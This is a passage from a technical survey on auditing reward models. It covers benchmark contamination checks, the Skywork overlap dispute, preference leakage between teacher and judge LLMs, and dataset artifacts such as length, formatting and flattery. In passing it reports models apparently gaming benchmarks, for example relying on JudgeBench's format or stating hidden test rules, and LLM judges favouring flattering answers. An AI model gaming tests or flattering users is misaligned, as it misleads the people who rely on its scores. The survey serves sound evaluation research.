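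4. It compares each test prompt with each training prompt and counts the runs they share.
5. It flags the training prompt if any count is above zero, so seven words in a row are enough.

If two prompts share one unbroken passage of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 12 and no repeated runs, the count is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7L-63.$$

Lambert's three sample matches are clearly copies, with counts of 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. A count of 1 may not indicate copying, since two unrelated prompts that both begin "Write a Python function to solve the following problem" would also match. An auditor should read a sample of the low-count matches before treating them as contamination.

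A clean result rules out long verbatim copies of prompts but little else. The check misses anything that breaks up the runs, such as a translation or a paraphrase that changes one word in every seven. It also misses short prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow" in RewardBench 2, which has only five words after the script drops "a". A test response that appears in the training data under a different prompt would also be missed, although running the script on the responses as well would fix this.

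### The Skywork case

In September 2024 the Chinese company Skywork AI released a set of about 80,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on it ranked first on RewardBench. Lambert's script then found that 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts shared at least one run of words with the Skywork prompts. Of these, 530 were math or coding prompts. The coding problems in RewardBench appear in six programming languages, with 44 to 53 matches in each, so the almost 300 coding matches may come from roughly 50 distinct problems.

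Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that they removed 4,957 pairs after the script flagged 5,402 training prompts. All the removed pairs came from the Magpie data that Llama 3.1 405B had written. They then retrained both of their reward models with the same settings.

| Reward model | Training data | Average | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
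| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 92.5% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| | Cleaned | 93.1% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Original | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| | Cleaned | 94.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

Both averages rose after the pairs were removed. Liu and colleagues point out that real contamination should have made the original scores higher than the new ones. They suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, but they did not test this.

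The result is good evidence that the overlap did not produce Skywork's lead. If it had, cleaning the data should have lowered scores most in Reasoning, the section with most of the matches, but Reasoning scores rose for both models. The overlap might have been harmless because the training data paired the shared prompts with new responses, generated by Llama and ranked by another reward model, ArmoRM, rather than with RewardBench's own answers and labels.

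It is much weaker evidence that cleaning improves a reward model. An accuracy of 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and each version had one training run. If accuracy varies between seeds by another 0.5 points, as is typical of the reward models Eisenstein and colleagues measured, the 95% interval for the effect of cleaning runs from roughly −1 to +2 points, so the original scores could still have been inflated by a point.

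The cleaned set still contained 445 flagged prompts, which matched 460 RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried removing every flagged pair and got nearly the same scores, which answers most of the concern about this remaining overlap. But filtering preference data can't remove what the base model learned earlier. If Meta did train Llama on these prompts, the 8B reward model was also exposed to them through its base model, even after the cleaning.

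Scores on other benchmarks are mixed. On RewardBench 2, which uses mostly unpublished prompts, the cleaned versions scored slightly lower (71.8% against 73.1% for the 8B model, and 75.3% against 75.8% for the 27B). Overlap with the old prompts is unlikely to explain those drops. On RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts, the 8B model's score fell from 71.8% to 64.7%, while the 27B model's fell by only 0.9 points. Contamination would cause a drop like the 8B model's, but it should also have caused a larger drop for the 27B model. Retraining each version several times would show whether the 8B model's drop was due to chance.

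The problem also affects datasets other than Skywork's. The same script matched 800 RewardBench prompts to Preference 700K, which has been used to train many open reward models, and 381 to Nectar, another popular dataset.

### Testing a model whose training data is secret

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same group (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built a far larger dataset. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used language models, guided by human labels, to select 26 million. Their best model, with only eight billion parameters, trained on the selected pairs and on discarded pairs with the labels reversed. It averaged 88.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model.

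Zhilin Wang, the lead author of HelpSteer2, thought this was too good to be true. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Wang objects that Skywork did not release the new data, so outsiders could not check it for overlap with the test items. Wang also objects that Skywork's paper did not test whether the reward models improved a language model in RLHF. Almost all of the benchmarks had been public since October 2024.

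Wang then tested for overfitting without the data. JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, includes 154 knowledge questions that end with an odd instruction to write the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still contained the answer, so a reward model that judged their content should have scored about the same. The best Skywork model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. The scores of four other Skywork models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points, including the version trained without the reversed pairs, which went from 74.7% to 70.1%.

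The best model therefore got 21 fewer questions right, and its closest relative 7 fewer. The difference between these drops is a little under three standard errors if no answers changed from wrong to right, and less if some did. This is fairly strong evidence that the best model relied on JudgeBench's format, but it doesn't show how the format got into the training data, which might have contained JudgeBench itself or other questions with the same instruction. Wang likewise says the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark.

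Wang also suspects that the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had seen test items in its training data, because it did much better than the newer Qwen3 8B. Wang reports gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but these seem to come from the Llama model trained with the extra reversed pairs. When both models are trained on identical data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. Llama also leads by 5.9 points on RewardBench 2, where contamination is less likely, so at least part of its advantage is probably real.

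A later version of the Skywork paper answers some of the critique by adding an RLHF test, a human evaluation and a detailed description of the decontamination. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, though about 23% of the flagged pairs turned out to be false alarms. They then searched prompts and responses together for matches as short as five words, and a language model that examined the matches confirmed none as contamination. This search is more thorough than Lambert's, but it would still miss the paraphrases and reshuffled multiple-choice options that worry Wang, and it does not explain the result with the five letters.

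As remedies, Wang proposes labels that show whether a developer released its training data, benchmarks with secret test pairs, and a standard test of how well each reward model trains a language model. An auditor of an added feature can use the deletion test now, by removing an irrelevant piece of the benchmark's format. If the gain shrinks, part of it came from familiarity with the benchmark.

### When the judge is related to the training data

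Language models now write much of the training data and also judge the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the model that writes the data is related to the model that judges the results. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

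Their preference leakage score measures by what percentage each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. If the average win rate is 50%, a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other model is. The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect does not appear with every pair of judges.

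The effect weakens as the judge's connection to the training data becomes more distant. The score was 19% to 22% when the data came from a model that had itself learned from the judge, 8.9% when the judge was from the same series as the teacher, and 2.8% when it was from an older series of the same family. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini. The judges apparently respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

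The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's choices between responses through DPO. A reward model also learns from choices, so it may absorb less of the teacher's style than a student trained on the teacher's text. Added features carry a more direct risk. If GPT-4o both labelled the test pairs and wrote the critiques used as the added feature, a higher accuracy partly measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself. The text-only baseline doesn't include those critiques, so it lacks this advantage. Comparing the two models on a few hundred test pairs relabelled by humans would show how much of the gain remains without GPT-4o's labels.

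Reward models have a similar bias towards their own base models. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own base model's responses somewhat higher than the other groups did, even when the training data was the same. Comparing how different groups rank the same responses avoids mistaking a better response for a favoured one. The direction of the bias varies among LLM judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own responses, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither.

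This bias largely cancels when both reward models start from the same base model. An added feature can reintroduce it, because a reference answer from GPT-4o will tend to resemble GPT-4o's responses. If GPT-4o's responses are usually the chosen ones in the test set, accuracy will rise whether or not the reference answer is good.

### Scores that count leaked items as wrong

Leaked test items are a growing concern with base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, options and answer all matched exactly. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base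 reproduced 9% and 1%.

The study then recalculated each benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{items that are correct and not leaked}}{\text{all items}}.$$

Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek lost 1.5 points.

The adjusted score is deliberately harsh because it counts every leaked problem as wrong, even if the model might have solved it anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7% because only 3.7% of the problems had not leaked, and it solved all of those. On GSM8K it solved about 86% of the unleaked problems and 91% overall. These figures may overstate ERNIE's ability, since the strict rule probably missed some leaked items, but they suggest that the adjustment also removes credit for many problems ERNIE could have solved without the leak.

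The evidence that contamination is getting worse comes mainly from comparing versions of one agent. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden test rules that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. The results for the four base models cover only one point in time, so they cannot show a trend, but they do show that a reward model can inherit contamination from its base model however carefully its developers filter the preference data.

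### When contamination explains a gain

Let $\lambda$ be the share of test pairs that any model in the experiment has seen, and let $g_{\text{seen}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gains from the added feature on the seen and new pairs. The measured gain is

$$G = \lambda\, g_{\text{seen}} + (1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the reward models with and without the feature share a base model and training pairs, and those pairs include 20% of the test set. On new pairs, the feature raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. On the test pairs that were in the training data, both models score 95% because they memorised them. The measured accuracies are 75% and 79%, so a true gain of five points appears as four. Shared contamination usually hides part of a gain because it leaves less room for improvement. It can still create a false gain if the model with the feature memorises better, for instance because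 it trained for longer.

The main danger is that the feature generator was trained on data from the test source and the baseline was not. Suppose a critique writer was trained on a complete preference dataset, including labels, before anyone split off a test set, while the reward models train only on the training split. The critique writer's data included 300 of the 1,000 test pairs. Its critiques favour the chosen response on those 300 pairs and are useless on the rest.

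| Test pairs | Text-only baseline | With critiques | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seen by the critique writer | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| 700 new | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 70% | 77.5% | 7.5 points |

Contamination could account for the whole gain because the critique writer was trained on the test set. An overlap check between the reward model's training data and the test set would not detect this. For the contamination to raise accuracy, the reward model must have learned to rely on the critiques, so they must also have been useful on its training pairs. They probably were, because the critique writer was trained on those pairs too.

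Splitting the results as in the table exposes the problem. With 700 new pairs and 15% disagreement between the models, the gain on new pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a real gain of four or five points. Marking the seen pairs wrong for both models also works, and gives 49% each, but it multiplies any true gain by $1-\lambda$, so dropping those pairs is better for measuring a gain. Marking them wrong only for the model with critiques would make a useless feature look harmful.

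Contamination is unlikely to explain either of the two gains examined above. GazeReward's gaze predictors were not trained on preference labels, and its baselines start from the same models as the gaze versions. In IFLLM, the conversations were new and the random forest does not take the responses as input, although the random split remains a concern.

Extra text deserves more suspicion. In the study by Ye and colleagues, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised a LLaMA2-7B reward model's reasoning accuracy by 20 points. GPT-4 Turbo may well have memorised the HumanEval solutions behind RewardBench's coding pairs, and LLaMA2-7B had probably memorised them less well. But the critiques could also have helped because GPT-4 Turbo is better at code. Memorisation can't have added much in the study by Shi and colleagues, because GPT-4o's references were barely better than the judges' own.

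Developers rarely publish the training data of models such as GPT-4o, so an auditor often cannot split the test pairs into seen and new. The best substitute is a few hundred pairs whose prompts and responses people wrote or collected after the feature generator's training ended. The auditor can run both reward models on these pairs and compare the gain with the published one.

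## Known artifacts in preference datasets

Accuracy can be misleading even when leakage and contamination have not brought information about particular test labels into an experiment. Researchers usually make training and test pairs by splitting one dataset, so if annotators chose the longer response in 60% of the training pairs, they probably did so in about 60% of the test pairs too. A reward model that has learned to favour longer responses will then score above chance on pairs it has never seen. An added feature that is effectively a measure of length can raise accuracy in the same way.

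### Length

The simplest check for length bias is to pick the longer response in every pair and count how often it is the preferred one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this for three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions; Stack, which pairs Stack Exchange answers by their upvotes; and RLCD, where a language model wrote both responses, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse. The paper also trains a text-only reward model on each dataset and another on a balanced version, made by dropping pairs until the chosen response is longer by any given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount.

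| Dataset | Always pick the longer | Reward model | After balancing | Correlation of score with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model was only six points more accurate than counting words, and balancing the training set reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Balancing also shrinks the training set, which may explain part of the drop. The reward models had low confidence on most of the training pairs. When they were confident and wrong, they had usually scored the longer response higher.

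Later work found similar patterns in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot replies. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report that the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of their test pairs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores that a reward model trained on this data gave to 4,000 responses, and they rise strongly with length. Zhao and colleagues found that scores climb steeply with length among short responses, level off among long ones and sometimes fall slightly among the longest.

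These figures make GazeReward's results on HelpSteer2 look weak. Its text-only baselines all scored below 55%, and the Llama 3 8B versions with gaze averaged 59.6%. If the chosen response is longer as often in HelpSteer2 as in HH-RLHF, always picking the response with more words would score 58%, which is better than all three baselines and close to the average with gaze. HelpSteer2 and OASST1 are both public, so an auditor can count how often the chosen response is longer in a few minutes.

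Total reading time is the most obvious proxy for length. A reader who spends a quarter of a second on each word needs 50 seconds for 200 words and 40 seconds for 160. The number of fixations, the distance scrolled and the furthest character reached also grow with length. Using average reading time per word removes most of the correlation between reading time and length. An annotator's decision time also grows with the amount of text, but both responses in a pair share the same value, so it can't by itself make a reward model favour the longer one.

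### Length is informative but insufficient

*Data Checklist*, by Zhang and colleagues, measures how much the text adds beyond length, which counting how often the longer response wins does not show. The measure is usable information, expressed in bits. Zhang and colleagues train T5-base, a small language model, to predict the label from different parts of the input and compare how well each version does. Each of their ten tests checks whether some part of the input provides more than 0.01 bits.

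Five of the tests for length used SHP, a dataset of paired Reddit comments in which the comment with more upvotes is treated as chosen. Two used the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

| Usable information about the label | SHP | HH-helpful |
|---|---|---|
| In the full text | 0.117 bits | |
| In the difference in length alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| In the text, beyond what length provides | 0.069 | 0.079 |
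| In the text after making the lengths equal | 0.031 | |
| In the full text, beyond the equal-length text | 0.073 | |

A well-calibrated predictor with 0.066 bits about an evenly split label is right at most 65% of the time, and one with 0.037 bits at most 61%. Length is therefore informative in both datasets, and more so in SHP, where one response is at least twice as long as the other in almost half of the pairs. Length doesn't explain everything the model can predict, because the text adds well over 0.01 bits in each case. The fourth row is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues made the lengths equal by repeating the shorter response, which may have confused the model as well as hiding the length.

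In the SHP column, the second and third rows by definition add up to the information that T5-base gets from the text and the length difference together, which is 0.135 bits. The text alone gives 0.117 bits, so adding the length difference as an input gained 0.018 bits, or roughly one and a half percentage points of accuracy, even though it can be computed from the text. The difference comes from separate training runs and may partly be noise, but a small reward model could get a similar gain from predicted reading time without learning anything about attention.

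Gaze could also reflect word rarity, since readers slow down on unfamiliar words. Across SHP, word rarity provides only 0.006 bits, although it passes the test in some specialist forums, such as the one for science questions. A property that predicts the label is an artifact only if it stands in for something else. Profanity, for example, passes the test in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, but Zhang and colleagues count this as a good sign because a dataset about harmful language should penalise some words.

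### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting in chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the figure for chosen responses first.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Average words | Contain a list | Contain bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 192, 160 | 38.8%, 31.7% | 7.6%, 4.5% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198, 175 | 34.5%, 27.9% | 3.2%, 2.6% |
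| Preference 700K | Mixed | 167, 140 | 15.0%, 10.8% | 2.4%, 1.7% |

Such shares translate directly into accuracy. Suppose a rule picks the response with a list when only one has a list, and guesses otherwise. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with lists, the rule's accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{s_c - s_r}{2}.$$

Predicting preferences from formatting alone gives an accuracy of 53.6% for lists in the Arena data, 53.3% for lists in UltraFeedback and 51.5% for bold text in the Arena data. Formatting is a weak predictor, but the three or four points that lists add over chance are as much as many added features are said to contribute.

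Reward models can learn such preferences from very little data. The same study removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs whose responses were identical except that the chosen one had a list. With about 100 such pairs among 71,600, the reward model preferred the list version in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 51.0% before. About 500 pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so a model learns less about formatting from each one than it did from these.

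Lists make responses longer, so part of their apparent appeal could be length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate the effect of formatting from that of length. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the difference between two responses with a few active features out of 32, so they don't have to choose properties in advance. A language model then describes each feature in words. In the Arena data, with length held fixed, headings, lists and bold text raise a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowers it by 31.

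Simple features of this kind predict preferences in the Arena data nearly as well as a reward model does. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, a measure of ranking quality where random guessing scores 0.5. Their features scored 0.700, and a reward model with three billion parameters scored 0.716. The Arena comparison excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where content should matter more. In HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789.

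The prompt mattered little. Predictors that used embeddings of the responses alone averaged 0.717 over the datasets, and adding the prompt raised this to at most 0.726. Movva and colleagues suggest that responses often reveal what the user asked. Even so, a predictor can do fairly well without checking whether a response answers the question.

Recordings of people reading a response can also carry information about its formatting. A list takes up more of the screen than a paragraph with the same number of words, so the reader has to scroll further. Lists also tend to leave out words like "the" and "to", to which gaze predictors assign little time, so the predicted time per word is probably higher. A rubric that asks for a "well-organised" answer, or a critique that praises one, also carries information about formatting.

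Annotator identity can improve accuracy in a more legitimate way, by capturing each person's formatting preferences. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotator identifiers, people disagreed about lists and paragraphs more than about any other feature. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this preference for each person, using 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by about 1.1% on their other conversations. A gain from annotator identity may therefore be real but reflect only a formatting preference that users could choose with a single setting.

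### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary data, so correlations cannot separate the two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one property. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the property, for instance by adding technical terms, and then rewrote that version to remove the property. The two rewrites form the test pair, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. The paper covers five properties with 100 pairs each, and three people judged each pair.

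Four reward models trained on the cleaned Skywork collection, which includes HelpSteer2, scored the same pairs. On average, they rated the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. They rated the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. They rated the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

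The reward models chose the version structured with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They favoured flattery, meaning excessive agreement with the user, slightly less than people did. LLM judges had a clear bias towards it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

The human figures rest on 85 to 98 pairs per property, excluding ties and split votes, so a share of 33.7% has a standard error of about five points. That is far too small to explain the 26-point gap for length. The individual judgments were much noisier. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs. A reward model would often disagree with such a majority even if its scores tracked quality very well, so the difference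 between the two preference rates is better evidence of bias than the rate of disagreement on individual pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find the source of the biases. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, even though people mostly rejected jargon in the controlled test. This is probably because responses with technical terms in ordinary data also tend to show more knowledge, so a reward model that learns to value the terms themselves has learned an artifact.

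Added text is the input feature most likely to introduce biases toward flattery, vagueness and jargon. Critiques from an LLM judge will pass on that judge's bias toward flattery. A summary of the user's history might make flattery easier to reward, because it gives the reward model the user's opinions to match responses against. A rubric with twenty short items can favour a vague answer that touches on all of them over one that explains three properly. Predicted gaze could introduce a bias toward jargon, since technical terms are usually long and rare.

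### Traces of the author

Language models' responses have recognisable traits, which the small classifier in *Preference Leakage* could detect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues note that Google's Gemma models use more emojis than Llama or Mistral models. If one model's responses are usually preferred in a dataset, their traits will predict the label whether or not anyone likes those traits.

Refusing requests is one such habit. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs that most strongly involved refusal, then recalculated the ranking of 30 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of the models moved by at least 50. Some models evidently refuse far more often than others, so a reward model that is trained on the original votes and detects refusals can give those models lower scores.

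The model's name directly identifies which model wrote a response, and a reference answer from the same model reveals this through its style. Human-written datasets may have the same problem. If a skilled volunteer contributed hundreds of responses to OASST1, that person's vocabulary and punctuation could predict the label. A grouped split, which keeps all of a writer's responses in either the training set or the test set, would test for this.

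### How pair construction creates artifacts

Researchers often collect several responses to each prompt and keep only two. For example, Movva and colleagues used the best and worst of four responses in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models. Comparing the best with the worst makes the labels more reliable, because annotators rarely confuse the two. It also strengthens correlations between ratings and other properties of the responses.

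Suppose ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with length, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the expected difference in length between two responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{length}}] = \rho\,\Delta_{\text{rating}},$$

with both differences in standard deviations. Two random responses differ in rating by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of four by 2.06. With $\rho = 0.2$, the longer response is the higher-rated one in 56% of random pairs but in 62% of best-and-worst pairs. The annotators' taste is the same in both cases. UltraFeedback's pairs, which contain the best response but not always the worst, fall in between. Real differences in quality become clearer too, so accuracy rises for good and bad reasons at once.

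Features that reveal which model wrote a response can have a larger effect. For example, suppose four models answer every prompt, and the strongest writes the best response 60% of the time and the worst 5% of the time. If it ends every answer with an offer of further help and the others never do, then by the formula for lists above, this closing line alone would identify the chosen response with 77.5% accuracy.

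Some datasets deliberately generate a worse answer to use as the rejected response, as RLCD does through its prompts, and this can leave clearer artifacts. Balancing the lengths in RLCD's data hardly changed the correlation between reward score and length, perhaps because deliberately unhelpful answers have other features that correlate with being short.

Even an attempt to make responses more varied can introduce an artifact. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one language model for four answers that reflected diverse values. Some of the answers recommended sustainability to people who had asked about outfits for a formal event or how to build a website, and mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Annotators probably disliked the irrelevance rather than environmentalism itself, since three quarters of them described themselves as politically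 centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these preferences could easily learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

### Reward models that barely need the image

In a dataset of questions about pictures, the picture is an obviously useful added feature. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on three such datasets, with and without the pictures.

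| Pictures in training | Pictures in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the pictures altogether lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. The third row shows that a reward model trained with pictures had still learned to rely mostly on the text.

The way POVID's pairs were built explains much of its result. Its builders made each rejected response by inserting false details into a correct answer, so a reward model could identify the rejected response by its irrelevant description, without using the image. The insertions also reversed the usual length bias. The chosen response is longer in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, compared with 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, text-only accuracy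 fell only slightly, so correcting for length would have left most of the artifact in place.

The shortcuts failed on other datasets. Reward models given pictures averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. One model trained on POVID scored only 47.8% on one of the other datasets. Li and colleagues also split the test pairs from the other datasets by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The models given pictures were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong.

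Artifacts can hide the value of a useful feature as well as make a useless one look valuable. On POVID, the text-only baseline left room for the images to add only half a point of accuracy. Testing on a second dataset that was built differently is informative in both cases.

### Preference or artifact?

People may want what these studies call bias. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. One annotator in Community Alignment reasonably chose a bicycle tour plan because its list format made the route easier to follow.

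The two studies of formatting disagree about what an unbiased reward model would do. *From Lists to Emojis* compares responses that differ only in formatting and says an unbiased model should prefer each about half the time. For Bharadwaj and colleagues, the target is the rate at which people prefer the formatted version. A model that chooses the structured answer 89.5% of the time is severely biased by the first standard but almost exactly right by the second. The second standard is better for a model meant to predict what people like, as long as the people judging resemble the eventual users.

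Tastes vary between groups, however. Movva and colleagues found that, with response length held fixed, flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in the Arena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. A reward model that learns to score jokes higher from Reddit data has learned a real preference of Reddit users, but it will still be wrong about the Anthropic crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF.

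In their controlled comparison for length, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which produces padding. People's dislike of padding does not show that they dislike detail, so the comparison shows less about length than it seems to. A better experiment would compare three versions of each answer: the original, a padded one and an equally long one with more useful information. If people ranked the informative version above the original and the padded one below it, while the reward model scored both above the original, the model would be treating length as a sign of information.

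Zhao and colleagues use a diagnostic that requires no new judgments. They report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A rule that always picks the longer response gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Suppose an added feature raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on the first group and lowers it from 60% to 52% on the second. In a test set where the chosen response is longer 58% of the time, overall accuracy still rises by 2.4 points. The split shows that the feature mostly strengthened the model's preference for longer responses.

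Whether a preference for longer answers is justified matters a great deal to someone building a chatbot but less to someone auditing an added feature, because a text-only reward model can learn to count words. Even if users do want longer answers, a gain that arises because reading time tracks length is no reason to collect or predict gaze.

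## Known artifacts in reward benchmarks

Benchmarks often contain artifacts that are new to a reward model, because their responses come from different sources than its training data. An artifact can raise the model's accuracy by matching a shortcut it learned in training, or lower its accuracy by reversing that shortcut. An added feature can therefore change a benchmark score a great deal just by strengthening or weakening one shortcut. To recognise this, an auditor needs to know how the benchmark's builders made each group of response pairs.

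### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench's 2,985 pairs mostly from existing tests. In many pairs, knowing who wrote each response is enough to pick the right one. The last column, calculated from the number of pairs of each type, gives the accuracy of a simple rule that doesn't judge quality.

| Section | Pairs | How the pairs differ | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
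| Chat | 358 | 290 set a strong model against a weaker one; 68 set a high-rated answer against a low-rated one | 91%, by picking the stronger model and guessing on the rest |
| Chat hard | 456 | 319 have a rejected response designed to mislead a judge; the others are ordinary comparisons | No obvious rule |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal is right in 490 and wrong in 250 | 66%, by always picking the refusal |
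| Reasoning | 1,431 | 447 set a human's solution to a mathematics problem against a model's wrong one; 984 set working code against code with a bug | 66%, by picking the human in mathematics and guessing on code |

In the Chat section, for example, 100 pairs compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Reward models aren't given the models' names, but they can learn to recognise a strong model's style. Chat no longer separates good reward models from mediocre ones. Starling-RM-34B matched ArmoRM, the best model on the 2024 leaderboard, on Chat but scored about 20 points below it on Chat Hard.

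Some cues that mark the better response in Chat mark the worse one in Chat hard. Many of the rejected responses in Chat hard look polished but answer a slightly different question, and in 47 pairs the rejected response is a deliberately unhelpful one from GPT-4. A feature that makes a reward model score polished responses higher would probably raise accuracy on Chat and lower it on Chat hard.

The safety pairs probably reverse the usual length cue, since a refusal tends to be shorter than the answer it replaces. If refusals are always shorter, picking the longer response would be right only in the 250 of 740 pairs (34%) where the answer is preferred. The code pairs are the cleanest because the two responses are nearly identical apart from the bug, but each of the 164 problems appears in all six programming languages, so an auditor should treat each problem as a cluster.

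### RM-Bench

RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses. It groups comparisons into three levels. The correct response is longer or has more formatting than the incorrect one in easy comparisons, has the same style in normal ones, and is shorter or has less formatting in hard ones. A reward model that rewarded only length and formatting would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

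The scores at the three levels are more informative than their average. Suppose an added feature changes a reward model's accuracy from 85% to 95% at the first level, from 70% to 71% at the second, and from 46% to 44% at the third. The average rises from 67% to 70%, but almost all of the gain comes from a stronger preference for elaborate style. A three-point gain at every level would be much better evidence that the feature helps the model judge content.

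### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues report the scores of 21 leading models from 2025, including some LLM judges.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong responses | Scores of 21 leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural errors, and errors that a model made on instruction | 67% to 87% |
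| Precise instruction following | 160 | Responses that break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 35% to 66% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong solutions | 62% to 90% |
| Safety | 450 | Responses that comply with a request they should refuse | 88% to 97% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | 81% to 98% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 67% to 91% |

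Unlike plain accuracy, the Ties score is high when a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

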